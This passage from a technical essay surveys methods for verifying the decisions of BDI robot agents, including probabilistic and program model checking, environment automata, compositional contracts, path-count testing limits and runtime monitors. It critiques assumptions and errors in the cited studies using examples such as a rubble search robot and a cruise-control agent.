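The outcome of an action is also uncertain, so the designer lists the possible changes in evidence and gives each a probability. The choice of which event, procedure or intention the agent deals with next is left open, so the whole program becomes a Markov decision process. A tool called CAN-verify obtains all the states of this process and passes them to PRISM. PRISM calculates the highest and lowest probability of an outcome over all ways of making the choices, and can produce a strategy that reaches the highest.

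In the main example, a robotic submarine has to find a pipeline on the seabed, survey it and report back. It can do each of these at low, medium or high depth. High depth is close to the seabed, where the submarine sees better but seaweed may catch in its thruster. It starts with evidence (0, 3) for having found the pipe. The probabilities of a good outcome are:

| Depth | Scan adds evidence for the pipe | Survey leaves the thruster working | Report gets through |
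|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 (adds 3) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.6 (adds 4) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| High | 0.9 (adds 5) | 0.6 | 0.7 |

PRISM gives a maximum probability of 0.81 for completing the mission. The best strategy is to scan at high depth and survey at low depth, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9 (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Sending the report doesn't affect the 0.81, because the mission counts as complete once the submarine has *tried* to send it. The maximum probability that the submarine believes that it has found the pipe, that its thruster works and that it has sent the report is 0.73, which is 0.81 times the 0.9 probability of success for a report from low depth.

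The minimum probability of completing the mission is zero because a scan at low depth can't lead to success in the model. Archibald and colleagues suggest only that such a scan could miss the pipe. Even a good low scan adds just 3 to the evidence for the pipe, which ties with the 3 against, so the submarine still doesn't believe that it has found the pipe and never starts the survey. If the initial evidence against were 2 instead of 3, the minimum would be 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The result therefore depends on the initial evidence, much as the hospital door result depended on the prior. Archibald and colleagues note that such weights could come from historical data.

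The maximum is a guarantee only if the submarine follows the best strategy. An ordinary BDI interpreter may choose any procedure that passes its test, so its guarantee is only the minimum. CAN-verify can't yet show users the strategy in readable form, because the strategy refers to the tool's internal encoding of the states.

All these results are about beliefs. An action in the model changes only the evidence, and no variable records whether the submarine has actually found a pipe. If the camera mistakes a cable for the pipeline, the model represents this exactly like a real find. The 0.9 for a high scan is therefore the probability that the scan leads the submarine to believe it has found the pipeline. Calculating the probability that it really has would require the rate of false alarms, like the 0.10 for the hospital's sensor.

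Archibald and colleagues deliberately avoided partially observable Markov decision processes, the usual models for an agent that can't see the true state. They argue that one can't always express confidence as an exact probability, and that these models take too much computation for large problems. Both concerns are reasonable, but a claim about the real pipeline would need the hidden state that they gave up.

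Their own models also grow quickly. Building the submarine model took 170 seconds, and checking the property about the three beliefs took less than a second. The paper lists 211 states and 35 transitions, but these numbers are probably swapped, since every state except the first needs a transition leading to it. In a second example, a drone photographs patches of wetland after a storm and reports which are flooded. As the number of patches increased, the time to build the model on a laptop rose exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours, while each check took less than a hundredth of a second.

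## Can an agent be verified without knowing its environment in advance?

Every proof so far has relied on a description of the hospital. The probabilistic proofs required a figure for how often the ward door is open, and the model checker confirmed every delivery only because the designer had left out the *misplaced* state. But designers also send robots into collapsed buildings and deep water, where nobody can supply such a description. One approach is to prove claims about the robot's choices, which depend on its beliefs and its program. Another is to describe many ways the surroundings might change and check the robot against all of them.

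In this section `B(p)` again means that the agent simply believes p, without a degree.

### Running a program every possible way

An ordinary model checker works on a model that somebody has written, and the model may differ from the program. *Program model checking* avoids this problem by running the program itself. Java Pathfinder, for example, is a virtual machine for Java programs. Wherever a program could continue in more than one way, Java Pathfinder follows one option, then comes back and tries the next. Once it has tried every option, it has covered every possible run. Ordinary tests cover one run at a time and can easily miss a rare one.

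Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, extended Java Pathfinder to BDI agents. Their tool, AJPF (Agent Java Pathfinder), includes Java classes for building interpreters for agent languages, and can check programs in any language whose interpreter is built with them. To check a property, AJPF looks for a run that violates it. If it finds one, the designer can study that run to see what went wrong.

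Properties can refer to the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, with `B`, `G` and `I` as before. They can also use `A(a)`, meaning that the agent's last action was a, and `P(f)`, meaning that the environment currently supplies the percept f (sensor information). GOAL's logic had nothing like `P`. However, the environment here is also Java code, often a simulation, so `P(door_open)` describes a simulated door.

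The results hold for the program as one particular interpreter runs it. Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues point out in *CAN-verify* that Gwendolen, an agent language that AJPF can check, always selects the first applicable procedure, whereas the formal definition of a BDI language usually allows any applicable one to be chosen. A Gwendolen program might therefore pass a check only because of the order in which its procedures are written.

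### Any percept at any time

A program that reacts to sensors needs input to run. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, provide this input without modelling the world. They list the percepts that the agent's program can receive, and the agent gets a random selection from the list whenever it asks for its percepts. The model checker AJPF tries every possible outcome of each random choice, so probability plays no part.

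For a hospital robot that senses only the door, such a check would cover every sequence of "open" and "shut" readings, including those from a jammed sensor. Every real hospital produces one of these sequences, so if a claim about the robot's choices passes the check, it is true even in hospitals the designer has never seen.

The list also allows combinations that should never happen. In a study of a car's cruise control, the checker covered cases where the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. Dennis and colleagues remark that a faulty sensor could report this. These extra combinations may make the checker reject a property that would hold in practice, but they can't make it accept a false claim about all runs.

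If the environment isn't known in advance, the claims have to be about the agent. Dennis and colleagues replace the safety property `□¬bad` (nothing bad ever happens) with `□B(¬bad)` (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening), and `◇good` (something good eventually happens) with `◇B(good)` (the agent eventually believes that something good is happening). They explain the first replacement as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but strictly speaking that is a different formula, `□¬B(bad)`.

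The difference between `□¬B(bad)` and `□B(¬bad)` matters when knowledge is incomplete. A robot with no beliefs about beds never believes that it is about to hit one, so it satisfies `□¬B(bad)` even if it drives into them. `□B(¬bad)` would require it to believe at every moment that it isn't going to hit anything. AJPF's property language only allows `B` before a simple statement without a negation, so the weaker formula is easier to write. A designer who wants the stronger one can introduce a positive statement such as `corridor_clear` and require the robot to believe it before setting off.

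### Searching the rubble

The main example of 2013 is a robot that searches for a person buried after an earthquake. The rubble is a grid of three by three squares, and the robot detects the person only when both are in the same square. At each moment its sensor may or may not report a human, and the model checker explores both possibilities. AJPF verified two properties of the robot's program, among others:

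`□(B(can_leave) → B(found) ∨ B(area_empty))`

`□¬B(human) → ◇B(at(x, y))` for each square (x, y)

The first means that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. The second means that if the robot never believes it sees a human, then for each of the nine squares, it will at some point believe it is there.

Neither property guarantees that the robot finds anyone. To prove that it does, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

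- Correct sensors: the robot believes it sees a human if and only if it is in the same square as the person.
- Correct movement: the robot believes it is at a square if and only if it is there.
- The person doesn't move.

The proof has two cases. If the robot ever believes that it sees a human, it is in the right square and has found the person, because its sensors are correct. Suppose instead that it never has this belief. By the second verified property, it believes at some point that it is at the person's square. Because its movement is correct, it really is there, and its correct sensors would then make it believe that it sees a human. This contradicts the supposition, so the robot must find the person. Dennis and colleagues also used an automated prover to confirm the theorem for the nine squares.

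The assumption about sensors combines two premises from the procedure proofs, true belief (used in the first case) and noticing (used in the second). The third assumption is also needed, because a person who can crawl from square to square might always be somewhere the robot isn't.

The assumption about movement is stronger than it should be. In the printed program, the robot records that it is at a new square *before* it tells its motors to go there. Its belief is therefore false during every move, and the assumption fails. Fortunately, the proof needs only

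`B(at(x, y)) → ◇robot_at(x, y)`

which means that the robot does get to the square at some point after recording it.

A second robot lifts the rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear, and only then lifts the person out. With arbitrary percepts, one cannot prove that it eventually believes the person is free, because in some runs the report never comes. AJPF could verify only the weaker property that if the lifting robot believes there is a human at some position, then eventually it either intends to free them or believes that they are free.

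The missing assumption is

`□(I(free_human) → ◇B(clear))`

With this assumption, one can prove that the lifting robot will eventually believe that the person is free after it receives a message from the searching robot. Like Rao and Georgeff's axiom against infinite deferral, the assumption rules out a robot that keeps trying forever. But it is about a particular pile of rubble and a particular sensor, so an engineer can ask whether it is likely to be true. It also allows the sensor to report "clear" too early, so the conclusion is only about what the robot believes.

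The two robots can be checked separately. AJPF verified that the searching robot sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that a simpler version of the lifting robot, which assumes the person is free once it has moved some rubble, acts on such a message. If every message arrives, the two results together imply that whenever the searching robot believes it has found someone, the lifting robot eventually believes that the person is free. Each check stays small because AJPF does not have to cover every combination of the two robots' states.

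### Satellites in formation

Dennis and colleagues also checked a program for satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Its engineers hadn't written it with verification in mind. Part of the system turns numbers from the sensors into simple percepts, such as "thruster x is broken", so Dennis and colleagues could compile their list of percepts by reading that part's code.

The engineers had tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" inserted hardware faults, and on physical models in a laboratory. The model checker still found cases that the program didn't handle. For example, a satellite might abort a manoeuvre and only then detect that another thruster had broken. The team added procedures for such cases.

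The basic theorem has two assumptions: if the satellite asks for a route to its position, it eventually gets one, and if it follows a route, it eventually believes that it has arrived. Given these, the satellite eventually believes that it is maintaining its position. Most of this conclusion comes from the assumptions. The program only adds that the satellite asks for a route, follows it and stays in place afterwards. Proving that the satellite really is in position also requires assuming that its position sensors are right.

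The checks took the following times on a laptop:

| What was checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite reaches its position, with no faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| It reaches its position despite repairable faults in one thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| It reaches its position or believes that a thruster is broken, with possible faults in all three | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| The lead satellite changes the formation from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

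The second row covers only one thruster because checking all three would have taken too long. Restrictions like this weaken the claim that the agent behaves properly whatever information it receives. In the first row, for instance, the satellite could never learn that a thruster was broken, and it could receive routes only to the middle of the formation. Percepts also changed only when the satellite acted. Dennis and colleagues list the percepts for each check, so readers can see what it left out.

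### Can good choices still do harm?

An agent that always chooses well given its beliefs can still hurt somebody if those beliefs are wrong. The cruise control study shows how a second theorem can address this problem, and how easily a gap can remain between the two theorems.

Loos and colleagues had earlier proved that a car won't hit the car in front if it follows certain rules. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that tries to drive at the speed limit, and used AJPF to prove

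`□(A(accelerate) → B(safe))`

so the agent accelerates only if it believes that it is a safe distance behind the car in front. They assume that the rest of the system calculates `safe` correctly.

The rules from the earlier proof are stricter than the formula above, because they require a moving car to brake when the distance isn't safe. A car that held its speed while the gap closed would satisfy the formula but break the rules. The agent's program has a procedure for braking when the distance stops being safe, but the formula doesn't cover it, so it needs to be checked separately.

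The assumption about `safe` also needs care. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The car behind takes up to one second to react and may be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that time. It can travel 31 metres before it starts to brake, and by then it is going faster than the car in front was when that car began braking. The safe distance is therefore about 41 metres.

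The formula printed in the 2013 paper gives about 1.3 metres. It omits the distance the car travels at its current speed before it reacts, presumably because of a copying error. If the car's software had the same mistake, the agent would believe it was safe at a distance where it could easily crash, and AJPF's theorem about the agent would still be true.

Dennis and colleagues give two replies to the general objection. The first is that nobody can guarantee what will happen in the real world anyway. The second is that a detailed model of the world also contains assumptions, but they are hidden in its code, where even the people who wrote it may overlook them. With separate theorems, everybody can see the premise that "the system calculates `safe` correctly". This seems right, and it is how one can notice that a term is missing from the formula.

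Their other reply is that the agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, so people want to know whether it would make the same decisions as a human with the same information. That is a reasonable way to judge a decision-maker, but passengers also want to know whether the car will crash, and they need the theorem about the car's motion for that.

We also expect a good pilot to doubt an odd reading. An agent can likewise choose to check a reading, as PRS did when it compared two pressure sensors before reporting a leak. A designer could use AJPF to prove that an agent never accepts a low-pressure alarm without checking the second sensor. Verifying an agent's choices can therefore cover part of how it forms its beliefs, as long as its own program checks the readings.

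### A drone in bad weather

*Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) uses an automaton to describe how the environment can change from one moment to the next, which arbitrary percepts leave out. Each state of the automaton is a set of facts and new tasks, and a transition rule lists the states that may come next. The automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that a state can have several possible successors, and the model checker follows all of them.

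The agent's program is written in CAN, the language also used for the submarine that searched for a pipeline. In each cycle, the environment moves to a new state, the agent perceives it, and the agent takes one step. Actions change the environment, but the agent learns their effects only when it next perceives. This improves on de Silva and colleagues' rules, under which the agent immediately believes that its action has worked.

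However, perceiving copies the whole state of the environment into the belief base, so missing and false beliefs can't arise through perception. Archibald and colleagues note that they don't yet support partial observation. The automaton can still represent a world that changes after the agent has looked. Of the premises for *deliver*, the method therefore tests persistence but assumes true belief and noticing.

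The example is a drone that patrols an area until it detects an object, such as a missing person, and then returns to base. If the weather turns harsh, it should park and wait. The object may appear at any time, and so may the harsh weather. Archibald and colleagues wanted to prove that the drone never returns to base in harsh weather, but the check failed for their first design. It could go wrong in two ways:

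- The weather turns harsh and the drone starts to park. Before it has finished waiting, an object appears. The goal of the patrol was to detect an object, so the drone considers the patrol complete, drops the rest of the waiting procedure and flies home.
- The weather turns harsh just after the drone has detected an object. Nothing in the return procedure makes it look at the weather, so again it flies home.

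The first flaw is easy to miss because the patrol and parking procedures each look sensible alone. In the corrected design, the patrol is complete only when the drone has detected an object *and* the weather isn't harsh. Returning is now a separate goal, which the drone interrupts in harsh weather. The corrected design passed the check. Its model has 282 states, compared with 167 for the original, and took a little over two minutes to build.

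Neither design passed a check that the drone always finishes its mission, because finishing depends partly on conditions that the drone's design can't change. There may never be an object to detect, or the weather may turn harsh every time the drone is about to patrol or return.

### What counts as a possible environment?

Archibald and colleagues say their method checks all possible behaviours of the agent in all possible environments. The possible environments are those allowed by a transition rule that they wrote by hand.

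In the drone's world, an object that has appeared never disappears, so a missing person who walks away isn't covered. The weather is assumed to improve after the drone has waited. Flying home takes a single step, so the weather can't turn harsh during the flight, and "never returns in harsh weather" means only that the weather isn't harsh when the drone decides to go. A designer could fix this by dividing the flight into several steps, but the drone would then need a procedure for a storm halfway home.

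The rule may also contain mistakes, like any other program. As printed, it has two cases that both apply when the drone has waited in harsh weather. One requires the weather to improve, and the other lets it stay harsh. Whether the drone ever gets home could depend on which case takes priority.

Still, the designer doesn't have to predict the environment exactly. Suppose one automaton allows every change that another allows, and perhaps more. Every run in the smaller environment is then also a run in the larger one, so any property that holds on all runs in the larger environment also holds on all runs in the smaller one. The designer therefore only needs to write an automaton that includes everything the real hospital might do, even if it also includes many other things.

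If the automaton models the ward door as never moving, one can prove that the robot always delivers its parcel when it finds the door open, but the result applies only to hospitals where nobody touches the door. If the automaton allows the door to open or shut at every step, the results apply to every hospital as far as the door is concerned. One can then still prove that the robot never starts through a door it has just seen shut, but not that the parcel arrives, since the door may stay shut forever.

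A more general environment thus helps with claims about what the robot will never do, but makes claims about what it will achieve harder to prove. At the extreme, every fact can change at every step, which is close to the arbitrary percepts of 2013. Verification soon takes a lot of computation, because each extra fact doubles the number of possible successors. Even then, the qualification problem remains, because the automaton covers only the facts that the designer thought to list. If `floor_wet` isn't among them, no run contains a wet floor.

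### Varying what the agent starts with

CAN-verify, which Xu and colleagues built for programmers who don't know formal logic, varies the environment in a simpler way. The user writes a CAN program and, optionally, some requirements in a fixed form of English, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds". The tool checks the program for simple mistakes and translates the requirements into temporal logic, which PRISM checks as it did for the submarine. CAN-verify also checks automatically whether each task succeeds on every run or at least on some.

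To cover several environments, the user lists several initial belief bases. For example, Xu and colleagues showed that a robot that cleans and inspects a two-floor building always completes its task, whether it starts on the first floor or the second. After the start, only the robot's own actions change anything, and they update its beliefs directly.

An initial belief base is a poor substitute for an environment if the beliefs may be wrong. Changing `at_F1` to `at_F2` makes the robot believe it is on the second floor. The tool has no separate record of where the robot is, so it can't represent a robot on the first floor that believes it is on the second. Running the tool with every possible belief base would show what the robot does under each set of beliefs, but not which floor gets cleaned.

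The tool is better at finding faults inside a program. Another example is a drone that collects dust samples and takes photographs at the same time. Both tasks need memory and storage. CAN-verify reported that the drone doesn't always complete its work, and one can trace the reason in the program:

1. The dust task takes the memory.
2. The photo task takes the storage.
3. The dust task can't finish without the storage, and the photo task can't finish without the memory.

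The drone always succeeds if it does the tasks one after the other. It knows that the memory and storage are in use, so no false belief is involved.

The time to construct the model grows with the number of floors in the cleaning robot's building, in the same way that it grew for the drone over the wetland. Xu and colleagues think this is acceptable for a tool that people use while designing an agent. That is probably true for small programs, but a designer who wants to try many initial belief bases has to construct the model again for each one.

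### Joining proofs about the parts

A robot's agent is only one of its components. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, a paper that they revised in August 2026, give each component a contract. The contract has an assumption A about the component's input and a guarantee G about its output:

`A(input) → ◇G(output)`

Contracts chain together much as Hoare's triples do. If each component's output is the input of the next, and each guarantee implies the next component's assumption, then the first assumption eventually leads to the last guarantee. Other rules cover components whose outputs branch or merge. The rule for merging relies on another form of the persistence premise, that each output remains available until the others arrive, and the user has to ensure that this holds.

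Each component can then have its own kind of verification. The example is a simulated rover that inspects twelve places in a nuclear waste store. It has four main components, and Luckcuck and colleagues used a different method for each:

- *Localisation* estimates where the rover is. They reviewed its code, because the simulation had no sensor noise and would have revealed little.
- *Navigation* drives the rover and reports when it has arrived. They tested it 47 times in simulation.
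- *Radiation Sensor* classifies each reading as green (below 120), orange (120 to just under 250) or red (250 and above). They proved this by hand in Hoare's logic.
- *Agent* decides where to go and what to inspect. They checked it with AJPF.

For the agent, one of the verified properties was

`□(B(danger_red) → ◇B(going(0)))`

where 0 is the entrance. If the agent believes that the radiation is dangerous, it eventually believes that it is on its way out.

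The agent's contract, however, refers to the radiation status that the sensor component reports. Luckcuck and colleagues used a translation table to get from the contract to the formula above. One entry replaces "the status is red or orange" with "the agent believes `danger_red` or `danger_orange`". Another replaces "the rover is at place i" with two beliefs, that it was going to i and that its movement has succeeded.

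Each entry in the table represents a claim that a belief matches something outside the agent. The classical rules rely on the same premises, but the shared language left them implicit. The table makes them explicit, but nobody has proved them, and Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that the link between contracts and verification is informal.

The translation also exposed a weakness in one of the agent's guarantees. The rover should inspect every place it reaches, but in the program the action `inspect` doesn't name a place. The rover could skip place 4, inspect place 5, and still satisfy the formula for place 4, because an inspection eventually happened. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore also checked that the agent comes to believe it has inspected the places it visits.

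The contract for Navigation guarantees only that the component reports arrival at a position if and only if the agent has requested that position and Localisation reports that the rover is there. A component that never moved the rover would satisfy this. The contracts therefore can't prove that the rover inspects anything beyond its starting place, although one of the system's requirements is that it eventually inspects all twelve places unless radiation forces it to leave.

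The simulations more usefully tested how close the rover got to its destination. On average it stopped 21.4 centimetres away. Luckcuck and colleagues had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres in each direction, and concluded that Navigation met its contract. But the worst run ended 43 centimetres away, which is outside the tolerance even when measured diagonally. (The reported standard deviation is 4 millimetres, but that run alone would push it above 3 centimetres.) The average doesn't show that Navigation met its contract, because the rules for joining contracts require a guarantee to hold every time.

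A failed movement can also leave the agent stuck. In the part of the program that Luckcuck and colleagues publish, the agent responds to a report of failure only by printing "Failure". None of the properties they describe covers this case, since those about reaching a place all begin with a successful movement. AJPF could probably have found the problem with arbitrary percepts if somebody had used it to check whether the agent always either continues its inspection or heads for the exit.

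Some components cannot be proved correct. Luckcuck and colleagues expect designers to verify machine-learning components by testing, such as a neural network that classifies camera images. Suppose the hospital robot used such a network to recognise an open door. AJPF could prove that, whatever the network does, the robot enters only when the network outputs "open". Proving that the robot enters only when the door is open would also require the contract that the network outputs "open" only when the door is open. A test on 10,000 images supports that contract for doors and lighting like those in the images.

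## How can the assumptions behind a proof be checked?

A proof about the hospital robot relates the robot's program to a model of its environment. If the model leaves out the beds in the corridor, so does every proof that relies on it, and none of those proofs will reveal the omission. Somebody has to compare the model with the hospital, by testing beforehand or by watching the robot at work.

### What a proof can't show

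In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that proofs about the programs in a missile-warning system could not rule out a catastrophic accident. Proving a program correct shows that it agrees with a specification. The specification depends on a model, which keeps some features of the world and ignores the rest, but the program's outputs affect the world itself.

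In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) recalls Smith's example of the American early-warning system that reported a moonrise as a massive missile attack in 1960. A proof that the system raises the alarm whenever its radar echoes fit the description of an attack could still have been valid.

Hoare claimed in 1969 that one can, in principle, work out every consequence of running a program from its text by deduction alone. The philosopher James Fetzer disagreed in *Philosophical aspects of program verification* (1991). He argued that deduction applies to a program as an abstract object, but what a physical machine does when it runs the program also depends on its hardware, and only observation can support claims about that.

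Both problems affect the hospital robot. Smith's argument applies to the beds missing from the model, and Fetzer's applies to a gripper that stays shut when the program sends "release". AJPF slightly reduces the second problem by running the agent's real code, though not on the robot's own computer.

But a proof still narrows what people have to test. A proof that the warning system raises the alarm *only* during an attack would have needed the premise that nothing except missiles produces such echoes, and an astronomer could have refuted that premise once it was written down. The hospital likewise gets a list of claims about its sensor, door and gripper that it can investigate. Writing a premise down doesn't make it easy to check, since "nothing else produces such echoes" covers an endless number of cases.

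### Too many runs to test

Given these limits, a hospital might prefer to skip the proof and test the whole robot. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) works out how many tests this would take by counting the paths through a BDI program. A path is one complete sequence of successful and failed actions. Testing every path is a demanding standard, but Winikoff and Cranefield argue that it suits agents because a procedure's effect can depend on what happened earlier, including failed attempts.

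Take a goal with two procedures, each consisting of a single action, a or b. If the agent gives up after a failure, it has two successful paths and two failed ones. A BDI agent normally tries the other procedure instead, which gives it four successful paths:

- a works
- b works
- a fails, then b works
- b fails, then a works

It also has two failed paths, in which both actions fail in one order or the other.

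In larger programs these numbers multiply. Suppose every goal has two procedures, and every procedure above the lowest level has two subgoals, with one action before, between and after them. Winikoff and Cranefield's formulas give these numbers of successful paths:

| Levels of goals | Gives up after a failure | Tries the other procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

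The program with three levels has only 21 goals and 62 actions, but it has about 18 trillion failed paths. Covering every path once would take nearly 780 years at a thousand tests per second. By comparison, an ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths.

Winikoff and Cranefield also looked at a real workflow program from Daimler with 57 goals. If each of its lowest-level procedures has just one action, the program has 294,912 successful paths without failure handling and about 966 billion with it.

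Failure handling creates most of these paths, but it also makes agents much more reliable. Suppose every goal has three procedures, every procedure above the lowest level has three subgoals, there are three levels, and each action fails 5% of the time. The main goal then fails 72% of the time if the agent gives up after a failure, and 0.81% of the time if it tries the alternatives. This calculation treats failures as independent, which is optimistic for the hospital, because a locked ward door would make every procedure that goes through it fail.

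An agent may reach its goal by a path that is still wrong, such as a traffic controller that succeeds by turning every light at a junction green, an example Winikoff and Cranefield mention. They conclude that testing a whole BDI system isn't feasible and that formal methods are a promising supplement, although in 2014 these methods couldn't yet handle agent systems of industrial size.

Testing a premise takes far fewer trials. Suppose the hospital shows the robot a shut door 300 times and its sensor never reads "open". The hospital can be 95% confident that the rate of false "open" readings is below 1%, because a sensor with a 1% rate would have a 95% chance of producing at least one in 300 trials. The number of trials needed doesn't depend on how many procedures the robot has. The trials have to resemble real deliveries. They also establish only a rate, so a proof that uses the result has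 to be probabilistic.

### The robot that clears rubbish

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, argues that verification alone is too narrow and that developers should combine it with testing. He distinguishes verification, which checks software against its specification, from validation, which checks the specification against what the users need. He uses the example of a robot that clears rubbish from a grid to show why developers need both.

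Each square contains some amount of rubbish, m. The robot has its own view of that amount, v, which may be "unknown". It explores the grid, picks up rubbish and takes it to a bin. It stops when it is holding nothing and v is zero for every square.

Winikoff proves informally that the robot reaches this goal. He adds up the rubbish in the robot's view, counting each unknown square as one unit more than the most that any square contains, plus half of what the robot is holding. Sensing an unknown square lowers the total. Picking up rubbish also lowers it, because held rubbish counts only half, and dropping it in a bin removes the other half. Moving leaves the total unchanged, but one of the other actions always follows a move. The total therefore falls until it reaches zero.

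The goal is about v, though, while the people who want a clean floor care about m. v and m agree for every square the robot has seen, as long as nobody else moves rubbish. If a visitor drops a cup on a square the robot has already cleared, the robot will still achieve its goal and stop, leaving the cup on the floor.

Removing rubbish can cause more trouble than adding it. Suppose a square has more rubbish than the robot can carry, and somebody clears the rest while the robot is at the bin. The robot comes back and tries to pick up the rubbish that was left. In the model, "pick" lowers v by the amount collected, which is now zero, so the robot's view doesn't change and it keeps trying forever.

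Winikoff suggests that the simplest way to extend the example is to add more robots that ignore one another. With the program as printed, a second robot could easily leave the first stuck like this. A test with two robots would probably reveal the problem quickly, but the proof about a single robot would still be valid.

Validation also requires users to understand what a proof establishes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating verified formulas into ordinary language so people without formal training can compare them with the requirements. Its example is the property that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A reader of the English version can at least notice that the property concerns what the agent believes, and ask about that.

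In a column that egdaylight quotes on the blog Dijkstra's Cry, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

### Monitoring the environment

Tests before deployment can't detect later changes in the environment, such as a door that starts to stick a year later. A runtime monitor is a program that reads events while a system is running and compares them with a formal description of what should happen. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) recommends monitors as a complement to earlier checks, especially for systems that new agents can join at any time.

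The description can be written as a trace expression, a formula that specifies which sequences of events may occur. Checking events against it usually takes time proportional to the number of events, so a robot can do it while working. Deciding what to monitor is harder, and the 2024 paper cites the view that this is the main obstacle to using monitors successfully.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, use a monitor to check the environment model. The designer describes the environment once, and the researchers' tools turn the description into a trace expression. This expression provides the environment in which AJPF checks the agent before deployment, and then serves as the monitor during operation. The monitor therefore checks the same assumptions that the proof relied on, without anyone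 having to restate them and risk an error. The researchers applied the method to a car's cruise control and a simulated Mars rover.

Suppose AJPF has proved that, given the environment model, the robot never starts through a door it has just seen shut. As long as the monitor has reported no violation of the model, the events so far are the beginning of a run that the proof covers, so the robot hasn't yet started through such a door. After a violation, the proof no longer gives any guarantee. The robot then needs a safe response, such as stopping, and the argument that stopping is safe mustn't rely on the assumption that has just failed.

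An assumption with "eventually" in it is harder to monitor. If the proof assumes that somebody eventually opens the ward door, nobody can show from a record of events that this is false, because somebody may still open it tomorrow. The assumption that the rubble robot's sensor eventually reports "clear" has the same problem. A designer can replace "eventually" with a time limit, such as "within ten minutes". The proof then relies on a stronger assumption, but the hospital can use a monitor to detect if it is false.

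A designer can also calculate which assumption a proof needs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method for systems in which a neural network interprets the sensor data. The method starts by allowing the network to output anything, then removes the sequences of outputs that could lead to a violation of the desired property. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network under which the property holds.

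For a robot that must never drive at a shut door, the true-belief premise is that the network does not classify a shut door as open when the robot is deciding whether to go.

A monitor can't check this condition directly, because it has access only to the network's output, not to the actual state of the door. The 2023 paper therefore also derives assumptions about the outputs alone. These wouldn't help our robot much. With no other information about the door, only "shut" readings rule out driving at a shut door, so the monitor would have to stop every delivery. Such assumptions are more useful for a vehicle whose starting position and response to commands are known, because the outputs then determine its commands and therefore where it ends up.

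### A monitor for *deliver*

Suppose the robot identifies the ward by reading a label next to the door. The designer writes a monitor that expects the following events:

1. The camera reports the label "Ward 3".
2. The camera reports that the door is open, and doesn't report it shut before the robot is inside.
3. The gripper reports that it is empty.

If a nurse shuts the door after the robot has seen it open, the persistence premise fails. The camera then detects a shut door where the description doesn't allow one, and the monitor signals a violation in time for the robot to stop in the corridor, still holding the parcel.

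Suppose the robot is outside Ward 8, and a scratch on the label makes the camera read "Ward 3". The robot drives in and releases the parcel. The monitor receives "Ward 3", "open" and "empty", the same inputs as for a correct delivery, so it signals nothing.

A more elaborate monitor that received the same events wouldn't do any better. Write `obs(r)` for the sequence of events that the monitor receives during a run r. If r is a correct delivery, r′ is a delivery to the wrong ward, and

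`obs(r) = obs(r′)`

then the monitor gives the same verdict on both. It either misses the mistake or raises the alarm for correct deliveries as well.

The designer therefore has to add another source of information. For example, a scanner in each ward could read the address on every arriving parcel. The two runs then produce different events, unless the scanner is wrong too. As with the two pressure sensors on the shuttle's tank, the designer only has to assume that the camera and the scanner don't fail together.

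### When an action stops working

A monitor can report that an action no longer has its usual effect, but the robot still has to do something about it. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose an agent that repairs its own procedures. It would have a "self-model" containing the preconditions and expected results of each action, including limits on time and energy. Their example is a Mars rover whose usual route between two points has become blocked:

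1. The rover exceeds the time limit for the drive, so the agent marks the action as failed.
2. If this looks like an isolated failure, the agent tries again. If an action keeps failing, its status changes from "functional" to "suspect" and finally to "deprecated".
3. A planner looks for a replacement among the actions that the agent already has, such as a different route. If it finds nothing suitable, the agent tries to learn a new action description.
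4. The planner puts the replacement into the procedure, and AJPF checks the result if necessary.

This is a research plan, and some details still need work. In the printed algorithm, an action fails as soon as its observed results differ from the expected ones. Taken literally, this rule would make every drive fail immediately, because a rover that has just set off hasn't reached its destination. Checking the time and energy limits, as in the example, avoids this problem.

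Stringer and colleagues suggest that the whole system may not need verifying again if the new action fully or partly achieves the results of the old one. They leave the exact conditions for later study. For a Hoare-style proof, "partly" isn't enough in general. If the old action has precondition P and result Q, and the new one has P′ and Q′, the old proof survives if

`P → P′` and `Q′ → Q`

and the new action also preserves everything that the proof needs it to leave alone. A new way into the ward that involves putting down the parcel fails this last condition.

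Properties that must always hold need more care, because these conditions cover only the states before and after the action. For example, a rover's new route may end at the right place but cross an area that the old proof showed it would never enter. The designer would have to check that property again.

Stringer and colleagues warn that learning from failure may be unsuitable for machines such as drones, where a controlled stop would be safer. They also assume that all the reports the system receives are correct, so an agent whose position sensor wrongly reports that it has arrived won't deprecate the drive action.

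### Trying again

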